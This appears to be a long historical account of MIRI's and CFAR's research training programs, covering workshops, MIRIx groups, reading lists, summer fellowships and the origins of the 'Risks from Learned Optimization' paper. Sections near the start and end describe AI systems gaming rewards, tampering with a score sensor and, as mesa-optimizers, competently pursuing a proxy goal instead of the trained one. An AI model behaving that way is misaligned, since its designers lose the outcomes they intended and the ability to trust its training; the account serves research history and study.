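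No published experiment appears to have come out of a workshop either. MIRI linked results from many of its logic workshops, but none from the machine learning ones. The year's main public results listed in MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) are theoretical. One of them, a classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate, covers a subject from two of the workshops.

Other researchers soon showed that such experiments were possible. In November 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* presented a set of gridworlds for testing whether a program avoids side effects, games its reward or copes with a changed environment. Two learning algorithms maximized the visible reward quite well but, as expected, failed the tests of whether they did what the designers wanted, because neither had any mechanism for this. Victoria Krakovna, a guest at the first machine learning workshop, co-wrote the paper, so the workshop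 may have influenced it. MIRI did not count the paper among its results.

The workshops covered a new subject, but many of the participants had attended MIRI's earlier workshops. Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, who attended all four machine learning workshops for MIRI, were veterans of the logic workshops. Eliezer Yudkowsky was at three of the four and Scott Garrabrant at two. Ryan Carey, a data scientist who joined the machine learning team in August 2016, was the only host who had not been to the earlier workshops. Of the 14 different guests at the three workshops in 2016, seven had already attended a MIRI workshop on logic or decision theory.

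The attendees changed most at the April 2017 workshop, where 13 of the 14 guests had never been to a logic workshop. They included university students, software engineers and people already working in machine learning. Some, such as Ethan Perez and Dan Hendrycks, later became well known for experimental work. The workshop was the last in the series and the only one for which MIRI recorded no topics, so it is impossible to say what a group with so few of MIRI's regulars did differently.

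### How the machine learning agenda ended

In August 2016, MIRI (2016) expected Taylor, LaVictoire, Carey, Andrew Critch and Stuart Armstrong to make "modest progress" on the new agenda. The following April, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) graded the results from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Most of the machine learning work fell into two categories. MIRI had predicted a 3 for each in 2016 but gave one a 1 and the other a 2, and it predicted a 1 for both in 2017. Its work on logical uncertainty and related questions got a 5 for 2016.

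Taylor and LaVictoire left soon afterward. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced their departure and four new full-time researchers: Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. All four had first attended MIRI's workshops on logic or decision theory. MIRI acknowledged that the staff changes had shifted its research priorities. By December, MIRI (2017) had placed most of the machine learning agenda under one heading of its agent foundations program.

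MIRI's official explanation, in its review of 2017, was that the machine learning problems had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other work. The researchers on the agenda had left on good terms for other projects, and their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less than planned that year. MIRI still considered the problems important and occasionally returned to them.

Taylor gave a fuller account in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS is short for the title of MIRI's agenda). She thought progress had been slow mainly because the problems were very hard. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition about what a solution might look like. Her most concrete work, with Carey, was on getting a system to recognize when its training examples leave a case undecided, and in retrospect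 it looked to her like a dead end.

Taylor also wrote that she strongly preferred theory to experiment, but these problems had turned out to be poorly suited to pure theory. In logic, a researcher can usually recognize a good solution. It was not clear that a goal such as getting a system to put a real sandwich in a room, instead of fooling the camera, could be stated mathematically at all. Although Taylor was officially in charge of the agenda, she had mostly worked on other things, including the logical induction paper.

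In 2017 MIRI began new research that relied more on code experiments, hired two engineers, and ran summer trials in which software engineers trained to become research engineers. The trials led to one hire. Early that year MIRI had also started to keep many of its results private, so outsiders cannot judge how well this training worked.

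## MIRIx groups and the reading list for self-study

MIRI's workshops took about a dozen people at a time and were meant for people who could already write proofs. MIRI had two cheaper options for those who couldn't do that yet or couldn't come to Berkeley. In March 2013 it published a list of courses and textbooks for self-study, and in May 2014 it launched MIRIx, its program for local groups.

### The course list of 2013

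Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, drew up the list with some of the organization's interns. In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013), Helm recalled that he had first thought Friendly AI was a programming problem. He had since decided that it was mostly a mathematical one, because nobody had yet formalized much of the theory behind self-reference, decision theory and general AI techniques. He recommended 22 subjects, gave a reason for each, and listed textbooks, online courses and classes at four leading universities.

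Machine learning and AI were only two of the 22 subjects. Helm warned that mainstream AI had no general theory of intelligence, so researchers would have to return to mathematics and build their own methods. Deep learning appeared only in a closing line of further suggestions, alongside game theory, decision theory and formal epistemology. This was a smaller oversight than it seems now, because in early 2013 the image recognition result that made deep learning famous was only a few months old.

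In the comments, a colleague of Helm's explained that MIRI wanted to hire great mathematicians rather than great programmers, even though most of its open problems were still philosophical. The main task was to turn vague questions into mathematical ones, as Claude Shannon had done with information. But the two had found no standard course or textbook on this skill that they could strongly recommend, so they left it off the list of 22 subjects.

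### The guide of 2014 and the argument about machine learning

In November 2014, MIRI replaced Helm's list with a research guide by Nate Soares (MIRI, 2014). The guide began with set theory, logic, computability and probability, followed by papers on MIRI's own topics. Soares dropped Helm's recommendations on machine learning, algorithms, numerical analysis, functional programming, and quantum and parallel computing.

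Soares gave his reasons in the comments on *MIRI research guide*, the version he posted on the forum LessWrong. Helm had chosen subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while Soares wanted only what a reader needed to understand MIRI's current research. One reader, who was trying to build a general AI in his spare time, objected that real AI programs always make simplifications, and that a theory of safety developed without knowing them might rest on assumptions that every real program violates.

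Soares answered with an example from chess. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, and he didn't need to know the tricks of existing chess programs to do it. Engineers then took about half a century to build a program that beat the world champion, and they needed detailed practical knowledge. Soares thought safety research still lacked its equivalent of Shannon's paper. Another reader replied that Shannon had at least known the rules of chess, while safety researchers who ignored practical AI might formalize the wrong problem and might not notice when practitioners found a better framework.

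Soares accepted that knowledge of current AI was useful and expected it to become crucial later. He also pointed out that MIRI had only three researchers and could not try every approach. But his guide was meant to bring a student close to the front of MIRI's research, and in 2014 a student could reach that point without ever training a model.

Soares added machine learning back in a later version of *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which mentions the agenda MIRI published in 2016. He listed statistics, machine learning and AI among seven basic subjects, and recommended Andrew Ng's online course for practical familiarity. The table compares this version with Helm's list.

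| Field | Helm's list, 2013 | Soares's guide, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and foundations | 6: set theory, mathematical logic, incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory, category theory | 6: set theory, computability and logic, first-order logic, provability logic, type theory, category theory |
| Probability and statistics | 3: discrete probability, Bayesian inference, probability theory | 3: probability theory, probabilistic inference, statistics |
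| Decision and game theory | None, apart from the closing line | 2: decision theory, game theory |
| Other mathematics | 2: discrete mathematics, linear algebra | 3: discrete mathematics, linear algebra, topology |
| Computing | 7: functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, complexity, quantum computing, parallel computing, program verification | 2: complexity, program verification |
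| Human reasoning | 2: cognitive science, heuristics and biases | None |
| Machine learning and AI | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 18 |

Logic, probability and decision theory grew from nine of 22 subjects to eleven of 18. The later guide's research topics also still came from agent foundations. A reader who finished Ng's course and wanted a machine learning problem to work on had to look in the 2016 agenda, which the guide did not cover.

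### How far reading took Soares

Helm's page attracted more visitors in 2013 than MIRI's donation page did, but only about a dozen people contacted MIRI about it that year. Soares was the one person MIRI named whom the list had brought to a workshop. He studied several of the textbooks, and MIRI thought he could not have attended the December 2013 workshop otherwise. He joined the staff in April 2014, replaced the list in November, and became executive director in June 2015.

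His case shows that a capable engineer could work up to MIRI's research by reading, but nobody knows how often this worked, because nobody counted the people who started the list and gave up. The list took the place of a degree's coursework, but it had no exams and no teacher to find the mistakes in a student's proofs. Students also had to support themselves while they studied.

### What MIRIx offered

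The first MIRIx group was in Los Angeles. Scott Garrabrant and a few others wanted to hold events like MIRI's workshops and at first called them something like "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI worried that people would think it was running them and suggested "MIRIx", after the independently organized TEDx talks.

On 29 May 2014, MIRI opened the MIRIx program to mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers anywhere. Organizers applied online, and MIRI reimbursed their expenses and asked for very little in return. A workshop could be several days of work on one problem, or some friends reading MIRI's papers over snacks and then going out to dinner. Sometimes a MIRI researcher could visit the first meeting, or join by Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions.

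MIRI said it paid because it wanted more people to think about AI safety, and because it wanted to find researchers to invite to its main workshops and researchers to hire. In his 2014 guide, Soares wrote that perhaps the shortest path to a job at MIRI was to study the reading material, attend the nearest MIRIx a few times, then go to one or two MIRI workshops and show an ability to contribute.

MIRI gave the groups detailed advice on how to do research only later, in its *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which was out by March 2019. The guide advised a founder to begin with one or two partners and to meet at least monthly. It suggested that members list the questions that confused them, split into small groups for 45 minutes, and try to turn a vague claim into one that is definitely true or false. It recommended spending less than half of the meetings, and ideally less than a third, on existing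 papers, because MIRI feared that people would go on absorbing other people's work and never start their own. A group could do all of this with a whiteboard, and the guide did not discuss running experiments.

At the end of 2014 the program had 14 active groups, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), and MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015. If the number of groups stayed about the same, each held two or three sponsored events, about as many meetings as a doctoral student might have with a supervisor in a month. Groups could also meet without asking MIRI for funding. MIRIx provided colleagues and refreshments, but no supervisor, salary or computers.

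### Los Angeles and the Benford test

Garrabrant, then a graduate student, was already working on logical uncertainty, the question of what probabilities to give unproved statements. In December 2013 he described his idea to Abram Demski, a smart person he knew from the local LessWrong meetup. He did not know that Demski was almost the only other person working on the same approach. Demski had published a paper on it in 2012 and had attended a MIRI workshop. According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, they started the group together in April 2014 and at some point realized that Garrabrant's idea was bad.

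The announcement of the *Second MIRIxLosAngeles Meeting*, held that June, ruled out questions about making such a reasoner fast enough for the real world. The organizers excluded practical work, regardless of the members' equipment or skills, because they were following MIRI's guidelines on research that would decrease existential risk rather than increase it.

In August, Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI, and soon afterward Garrabrant gave the group a new project, the Benford test. In many collections of numbers, the first digit follows Benford's law: it is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1% of the numbers begin with a 1. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. A tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below, is a power of 3, but probably nobody will ever learn its first digit. Someone who has to estimate quickly how likely that digit is to be a 1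 should answer 30.1%, even though it either is a 1 or isn't.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, made this into a formal requirement. Let M(sₙ) be the probability that a program gives to the nth statement in an endless series of this kind. The program passes if

lim M(sₙ) = log₁₀ 2 as n → ∞

A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the code. The general version of the test therefore covers every series in which a share p of the statements is true and no fast program can pick out a subset with a different share. The algorithm that passes it is not given p in advance. It searches for simple classes that contain the statement in question and checks how often their members have proved true. It also searches within them for narrower classes where the share is clearly different, then chooses the probability that best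 withstands these challenges.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It also isn't designed to obey the ordinary laws of probability in the long run, and Garrabrant noticed that the probability it assigns to a single statement might never converge.

The Los Angeles group deserves credit for the problem and part of the work on it. Garrabrant says the members thought about it for six months and repeatedly failed. He found the algorithm himself in March 2015 and became a MIRI contractor to turn it into a paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) lists six authors, and the later conference version places three of them at UCLA and Demski at the University of Southern California. Garrabrant does not say which of the other authors had belonged to the group.

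In MIRI's view, its most important advance of 2015 was probably to divide the problem of logical uncertainty into two parts. One was the kind of pattern recognition that the Benford test measures, and the other was respecting known logical relationships between statements. In February 2016 Garrabrant saw that a single condition covered both: no gambler with limited money should be able to win without limit by betting against the reasoner's probabilities. That condition became the basis of "Logical Induction", by Garrabrant and colleagues.

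Both founders later joined MIRI's staff, Demski after working as a paid research associate. Alex Mennen, the group's listed contact, attended MIRI's July 2018 workshop for research interns as one of the MIRI participants. The group therefore brought in researchers as MIRI had hoped, but its founders were already a doctoral student and a published specialist when it began.

### Canberra and Waterloo

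The Canberra group's known result also came from people at a university. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), by Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, began at a MIRIx workshop, and an Australian Research Council grant paid for part of the work. Everitt and Leike were Hutter's doctoral students at the Australian National University.

Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory by what it is a sign of. In one of the paper's puzzles, a parasite makes people want to pet kittens. Petting is pleasant and harmless, but an evidential agent refuses because petting would be a sign of infection. In another version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that treats its whole future plan as evidence knows that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of health, and skips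 the doctor, whereas one that treats only its next action as evidence goes to the doctor.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter proved that causal decision theory does not split into two versions in this way. A causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten, which is the best outcome here, but it does badly in other puzzles. They concluded that neither theory was the final answer. They also wrote a program that calculated what each theory recommends in five puzzles, using only the theories' definitions and no learning from data.

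By 2018 Everitt and Leike were both at DeepMind, where they co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a plan for training systems on a reward learned from their users. Both had worked on DeepMind's gridworld experiments in 2017. At least two MIRIx participants therefore moved into machine learning, but they had the help of doctoral training and then a large laboratory.

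Four people came to an ordinary, more modest workshop in Waterloo, Ontario, on 7 February 2015, according to a report sent to the group's mailing list (Eisenstat, 2015, *MIRIxUW workshop report*). They discussed three papers on assigning probabilities to logical statements and read mainly one of them, by Paul Christiano. It drew on five fields, and Sam Eisenstat decided that first-order logic was the most useful one for the group to learn. He suggested a textbook that Soares had recommended and offered to give lectures. He planned to continue with the same three papers at the next meeting (Eisenstat, 2015, *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*).

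The Waterloo group has no published results on record, but Eisenstat disproved Garrabrant's conjecture about counterfactuals that summer and later joined MIRI's staff.

### Groups without recorded results

Most of the other groups left even less behind. *MIRIx Tel-Aviv* (2014) announced a July workshop on probabilities for logical statements, but no record of any results exists. The organizers of *MIRIxVancouver workshop* (2014) had trouble finding a date in October. In November, one of them instead hosted an afternoon on systems that accept correction, which he described as "a bit smaller than a MIRIx". People without the mathematics could come if they knew the other material especially well.

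MIRI used the name "MIRIx" loosely. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford hosted a MIRIx workshop attended by Christiano and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, all of whom already knew the subject. In its 2014 and 2015 reviews, MIRI reported the number of groups or events, but not how many people came or what they learned.

MIRI ended the program in 2024. The program's page still lists 15 groups in ten countries, with a contact for each, but not when they met or what they produced. The Waterloo group is not on the list.

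## The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, 2015–2019

In July 2015 CFAR and MIRI began a summer program that brought newcomers together for two to three weeks of teaching and research. Neither Soares's guide nor the MIRIx groups had given newcomers a regular teacher. The program was free for those invited. CFAR first taught its reasoning techniques, then MIRI explained its view of AI safety, and then the fellows spent several days on research with MIRI's staff.

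The organizers decided on the first program at the last minute. They considered waiting until 2016, because most people already had summer plans and few could get three weeks off at short notice, but they went ahead on condition that they found at least 14 good participants. They thought nobody could have planned such a program a year earlier. The danger from AI had only recently become a respectable subject, and mathematicians who would once have been hard to interest were now applying.

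### Admission

In 2015 the organizers set no formal prerequisites, but they looked for mathematical talent and knowledge. They expected some fellows to know CFAR's material or Yudkowsky's essays well and others to be new to both. The fellows were supposed to teach one another and split into separate sections when their levels differed too much.

Applicants filled in a form, and the promising ones had an interview. MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* said its purpose was to get "an overall sense of you as a person and as a thinker", and many of its questions were optional. This process was looser than doctoral admissions, which made it easier to admit a self-taught programmer, but it depended heavily on the interviewers' judgment.

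The timing also excluded some people. In a comment on the 2018 announcement *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, one reader regretted that the program clashed with three AI conferences, including ICML, a major machine learning conference held that July. The organizers replied that university schedules and staff availability had left them no better dates, and promised to take the conferences into account the following year.

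### The schedule in 2016

The 2016 program lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, who ranged from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. MIRI described four phases:

- CFAR ran a four-day retreat, followed by a day of rest.
- MIRI taught a two-day course on its research agenda.
- The group worked on research topics together for three days, much as at a MIRI workshop, and then had another day off.
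- The last three days were for other activities. Fellows practiced forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasters give numerical probabilities and later check them against events. They also had individual conversations with MIRI's researchers, discussed how to think about security, and planned future work.

The fellows therefore had three days of joint research, less than half the length of a typical workshop in 2013. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) had described the program as a crash course on MIRI's research projects and a way to develop "new problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions". That description fits the schedule better than another phrase in the announcement, "high-intensity research retreat".

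Fellows got two weeks of undivided time with free food and lodging, but the program paid no salary and led to no qualification. In *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019*, CFAR asked fellows to stay on site at its venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, and to have no large deadlines just after the program.

### Four skills

From the start, the organizers promised to improve participants "as far as possible" in four skills. By 2019 they had rewritten the descriptions but still listed four skills. The table compares the last two versions.

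| 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|
| CFAR's reasoning techniques, from both its introductory and its more advanced workshops | Understanding what drives human thinking, so as to correct for one's own biases and blind spots |
| Clear reasoning about the foundations of AI and other difficult philosophical problems, as taught in Yudkowsky's essays | Noticing gaps in an argument, particularly in predictions about AI |
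| Forecasting the development of AI and the effects of attempts to make it safe, as in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | Knowing the main disagreements among leading researchers, and being able to judge their proposals |
| Technical research on alignment, with crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory | Finding a good question, making progress on it, and sharing the results through talks and papers |

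The three crash courses of 2018 came straight from MIRI's own agenda. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divided the design of highly reliable agents into four subjects, and the courses covered three of them. (Reflection here means reasoning about successors smarter than oneself. The fourth subject was how an agent should model the world.)

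In 2019 the organizers no longer named any branch of mathematics in the list and put more weight on understanding why researchers disagree, which would have made it more relevant to an experimentalist. But the intended audience had not changed much. The organizers told applicants that the summer program was more mathematical than CFAR's workshops for computer scientists and aimed more at people interested in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Embedded agency was MIRI's newer name for much of agent foundations.

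Neither version mentions programming, statistics or experimental design. Fellows might have picked up some of this from one another during the research days, but the organizers did not promise to teach it.

### Cohorts and hires

The 2015 program was probably larger than the 2016 one, which MIRI called a "smaller and more focused version". The organizers planned for 20 to 24 participants in 2018. In 2019, at least 20 people other than MIRI's staff wrote for the program's writing day, which suggests a cohort of about the same size.

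The first summer program recruited well for its size and length. It lasted about three weeks and had at least 14 fellows, and MIRI credited it with one full-time and two part-time researchers. MIRI did not name them, but if the full-time researcher was one of the six who had first come to a workshop, the summer program was only partly responsible for recruiting that person.

As with the workshops, the hires do not show how much anyone learned, because MIRI might have chosen the same people after a long enough interview. MIRI said that finding staff was a useful result of the program but not its main purpose.

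### Two days of writing

The posts that all the fellows had to write on one day in 2018 and one day in 2019 give some evidence of what they thought about. On 10 July 2018, the fourteenth day of that year's program, everyone at the program spent the day writing posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a public website for alignment research that opened in a test version that day. The organizers repeated the exercise on 22 August 2019, again the fourteenth day of the program.

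The collections are in Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, with 28 posts, and Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, with 32 after the announcement. The table sorts each post by its main subject, using these rules:

- Decision theory and logic: how an idealized reasoner should choose, assign probabilities, handle proofs, or think about what would have happened otherwise.
- Other conceptual work: any other argument or definition, for example about what counts as an agent or how fast AI will develop.
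- Discussion of machine learning: arguments or mathematics about neural networks, classifiers, reinforcement learning or similar methods.
- Reported experiment: a result that the writer obtained by training or testing a model.

| Main subject | Fellows, 2018 | Staff, 2018 | Fellows, 2019 | Staff and organizer, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory and logic | 14 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Other conceptual work | 8 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
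| Discussion of machine learning | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Reported experiment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 2 | 27 | 5 |

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote the staff posts in both years, along with Matthew Graves in 2019. MIRI listed Graves among its staff and interns. The organizer is Ben Pace, who announced the 2019 writing day. Everyone else counts as a fellow, including Evan Hubinger, a MIRI intern in 2018.

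The figures for 2019 are rougher than those for 2018. Published summaries cover 26 of the 28 posts from 2018 but only nine of the 32 from 2019, and the rest are categorized by title. A few could fit other categories, such as an analysis of a situation in the board game Secret Hitler, which is counted here as reasoning about probabilities. The apparent move away from decision theory between the two years is therefore weak evidence of a change. It is safer to conclude that few posts were about machine learning, since it was the subject of only seven of the fellows' 53.

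### What the posts were about

Many of the posts on decision theory discussed standard puzzles. In 2018, Linda Linsefors, one of the organizers of that spring's AI Safety Camp, wrote three posts on probability and betting. Another fellow discussed Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and promises an absurdly large reward. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify paying. The fellow argued that an agent who pays can be exploited by anyone with a similar story, and suggested that logical induction, which rules out a certain kind of exploitation, might help to build an AI that refuses.

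In 2019 Donald Hobson set out to define logical counterfactuals using proof length, an approach that had not worked for MIRI in 2015. He treated a proof as a walk through a network of equivalent statements and planned to base his definition on something like the walk's length. His post covered only the first part of this plan.

"Thoughts from a Two-Boxer", which a fellow wrote during the writing day, set out to defend causal decision theory's answer to Newcomb's problem. In the problem, a player can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the second box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. By the end of the post, the fellow understood why people in AI safety tend to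 reject this answer, and wondered whether the post still had a purpose. Pace explained in *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2* that academic philosophers mostly ask how a person should choose, while AI researchers ask which decision procedure to program into a machine. Pace liked that the post showed someone working this out independently.

Another of the conceptual posts, from 2018, was about a system that learns people's values by watching them. Suppose Alice is unsure which of five moral theories is right, and acts on a weighted average of the five. Bob is certain of his values, which are that same weighted average. The two will behave almost identically, so the system cannot tell them apart. But a decisive argument for one theory would change Alice's behavior and not Bob's.

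The posts on machine learning were closer to experimental work, but they too consisted of proposals and arguments. Daniel Filan, a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 2018), described the goal of translating a trained neural network into code that its developers could read and check. Alex Mennen discussed the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero as a model for training AI more safely.

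Eric Langlois wrote about a program that maximizes a flawed measure of reward, and asked how much it can lose. A short derivation gives the idea. Let V be the true value of a way of acting and W the value according to the flawed measure. Let p be the way of acting that is truly best, and q the one that scores best on the flawed measure. The program chooses q, so it loses V(p) − V(q). Since q scores at least as high as p on the flawed measure, W(q) − W(p) cannot be negative, and adding it gives an upper limit:

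V(p) − V(q) ≤ [V(p) − W(p)] + [W(q) − V(q)]

The first bracket is large if the measure undervalues the best way of acting, and the second is large if the measure overvalues the way the program chose. A designer can therefore ignore the measure's mistakes about situations that neither way of acting leads to. Langlois used this insight to propose a method for learning rewards, but did not report testing it.

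### Limits of the evidence

The absence of experiments from the writing days is very weak evidence about the fellows' abilities. A person can write down an argument in a day, but an experiment usually takes much longer, and the organizers had asked for ideas that people had been thinking about. The low number of posts about machine learning is better evidence of the fellows' interests, because discussing machine learning takes no longer than discussing decision theory.

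It is harder to tell where those interests came from. By the fourteenth day, the fellows of 2018 had probably taken the crash courses in logical uncertainty and decision theory, and nobody had collected similar posts when they arrived for comparison. Some were clearly familiar with their subjects before the program. Hubinger wrote about dependent type theory, a kind of logic in which a computer can check proofs, which he had worked with during his internship at MIRI.

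A day's post also doesn't show what its writer would do next, as the best-known paper to come out of the program illustrates.

### "Risks from Learned Optimization"

Hubinger was studying mathematics and computer science at Harvey Mudd College in California. He ran the college's club for effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and met people from MIRI at one of the movement's conferences. They invited him to a programming internship, during which he attended the 2018 summer program.

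In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020), Hubinger recalled that people at the program were talking about "optimization daemons", a name for the worry that a model trained for one goal might end up pursuing another. He and some other participants decided to look into it. This led to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, which appeared in June 2019, about eleven months after the program.

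The four first authors, Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, contributed equally. Garrabrant was the fifth. All four had published a post on the writing day, but none of the posts was about trained neural networks:

- Hubinger's was the one on type theory.
- Van Merwijk listed alignment problems that economists might work on. (Pace's collection leaves this post out.)
- Skalse argued that two identical programs can want different things, because each tries to get resources for itself.
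- Mikulik wrote about a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to the shorter ones.

Mikulik's post was the closest in subject to the paper. The method he discussed sets no limit on how long a program can run, so a short program could simulate a whole universe in which life evolves. Its inhabitants might work out that somebody is using the program's output as a prediction, and alter the output for their own purposes. A search for good predictors would then have found something with goals of its own. Another fellow's post argued that misaligned "subagents" were unlikely to arise in classifiers, because sorting things into categories does not require memory of earlier inputs. Fellows were evidently thinking about the question, but a reader could hardly have guessed from the 28 posts which four people would write the paper.

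### A search inside a search

Researchers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce a "loss", which measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples. The usual procedure, gradient descent, makes many small changes, each meant to improve the network's performance on the examples it has just processed.

Researchers know only that the finished network did well on the training examples, and several different kinds of network could have done that. Hubinger uses the term "does-the-right-thing abstraction" for the assumption that the network is trying to achieve whatever the training rewarded, and he considers this assumption unreliable.

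A network trained to get through mazes might learn rules of thumb about when to turn left or right. Or it might learn to look at the whole maze, search through the possible paths, and pick the best one. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a mesa-optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for one that scores well by some standard. Gradient descent is an optimizer that searches through possible networks, and here it has found a network that is also an optimizer. "Mesa" comes from Greek and is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the network's search takes place one level below gradient descent's.

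The network's search needs a standard for which path is best. Suppose the exit is in the top right corner of every training maze. A network that looks for the exit and a network that looks for the top right corner will choose the same paths, so training does not favor either one. If the exit is somewhere else in a later maze, the second network will plan an efficient route to that corner instead of the exit.

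In symbols, write M for the network, θ for its parameters, L for the loss and x for a maze. Training looks for

the θ that minimizes the average of L(M(x)) over the training mazes

whereas a trained mesa-optimizer computes

M(x) = the path p that maximizes O(p, x)

where O is the network's own standard. O does not appear in the first formula. Training affects it only indirectly, by rejecting networks whose standard leads to bad paths in the training mazes.

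A network with poor rules of thumb would also fail in unfamiliar mazes, perhaps by wandering. The mesa-optimizer is more worrying because it still plans well when it fails. This does no harm in a maze, but a far more capable system might pursue the wrong goal just as competently.

The paper's distinction between outer and inner alignment became widely used. Outer alignment means choosing a loss or reward that would lead to good results if a system optimized it. The Atari program that tampers with its score sensor is an outer failure, because tampering maximizes the reward its programmers chose. Inner alignment means getting a mesa-optimizer to pursue the objective it was trained on. This can fail even when the reward is perfect.

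Hubinger and colleagues asked when trained models will be optimizers, including when they should not be, and what goals they will have. They answered with definitions and arguments. Although the paper is about machine learning, it contains no experiments, such as training a network to see whether it becomes a mesa-optimizer.

It therefore counts as theory by the definition used here, and Hubinger described his work the same way. After the paper, he interned at OpenAI, where he did what he called theoretical research with Paul Christiano. He then did similar research at MIRI, although he later turned to experiments as well. In 2020 he thought that he and many of his MIRI colleagues agreed that inner alignment was the main obstacle to making scaled-up machine learning safe. Many of them concluded that researchers should look for a different way to build AI. Hubinger was more hopeful about solving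 the problem within machine learning, so he studied systems like the existing ones.

The summer program contributed more to this paper than MIRI's April 2013 workshop did to the robust cooperation paper, whose main author arrived with a draft. Hubinger found both his question and his collaborators at the program, though most of the work must have been done afterward. Hubinger and colleagues thanked 14 people by name for comments on earlier versions, among them Christiano, Demski, Linsefors and Jan Leike, which is more specialist feedback than most doctoral students get on a first paper.

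## CFAR's workshops for computer scientists

The summer fellows spent their first days on CFAR's reasoning techniques, which CFAR also taught at its general workshops. From 2016 it taught them to people in computing, along with some material on AI risk. It held one workshop for machine learning researchers in September 2016. From February 2018 until early 2020, CFAR and MIRI ran a series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS).

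### What CFAR taught, and why

Nobody in the 2010s could test predictions about machines much smarter than people the way a programmer tests code, by running it and seeing whether it fails, so a researcher could follow a bad argument for years. CFAR hoped that better reasoning habits would partly make up for the missing feedback. In a grant application, Anna Salamon argued that even very intelligent people have biases that are especially likely to distort their judgment about alignment. She added that leaders of the field had found practice in overcoming these biases crucial to progress. Her summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community* (2023) contains no evidence for this beyond the leaders' opinion.

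One of CFAR's techniques, goal factoring, is meant for decisions that feel stuck. A person lists what an activity does for them and what they dislike about the alternative, then looks for a plan that meets each need separately. Benja Fallenstein had worked with MIRI while in graduate school, but the idea of leaving her doctoral program for a job there felt wrong to her, and she found it hard to say why. CFAR (2017) reports in its case studies that, after attending a workshop in July 2013, she talked to a staff member and used goal factoring to work out what was bothering her. She saw that it could be fixed and made plans to join MIRI.

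Double crux is a technique for working through disagreements. Suppose Ann expects AI to outperform people at most work within 50 years, and Ben doesn't. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it were wrong. Ann might give up her prediction if she learned that fundamental discoveries were dwindling, and Ben might accept it if he learned that they would continue. Whether discoveries will continue is then a crux for both, and they can discuss that instead of repeating their conclusions.

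Nate Soares estimated that 5–10% of MIRI's research output came from what its staff had gained from CFAR. Jessica Taylor thought that CFAR had made her 15–20% more productive. When she was stuck on a research question, she used an introspective technique called focusing, asking herself why she thought a solution was possible and examining the intuitions that came up. Both figures are guesses by people whom CFAR chose as examples of its success, and nobody measured their work before and after.

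Several of the case studies are mainly about career choices. Patrick LaVictoire thought that CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. Scott Garrabrant decided at the 2015 summer program to join MIRI, and finished his doctorate in five months. He thought that without the program he would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken a postdoc instead.

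### The workshop for machine learning researchers

Salamon applied for funding to run a 2016 workshop for 45 of the most promising AI students, from undergraduates to postdocs, and to keep in touch with them afterward. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks to humanity's survival, recommended a grant of $111,757. The grant was part of the first round of the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers after peer review. The institute knew CFAR well, since four of its five founders had attended CFAR workshops.

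Timelines Wiki does not specify which event the grant paid for, but CFAR staff later identified it as "CFAR for ML", held in September 2016. The event combined most of an ordinary CFAR workshop with an extra day of discussion about alignment. It had about 23 participants, roughly half the number in the application. If the whole grant went to this event, it cost about $4,900 per person.

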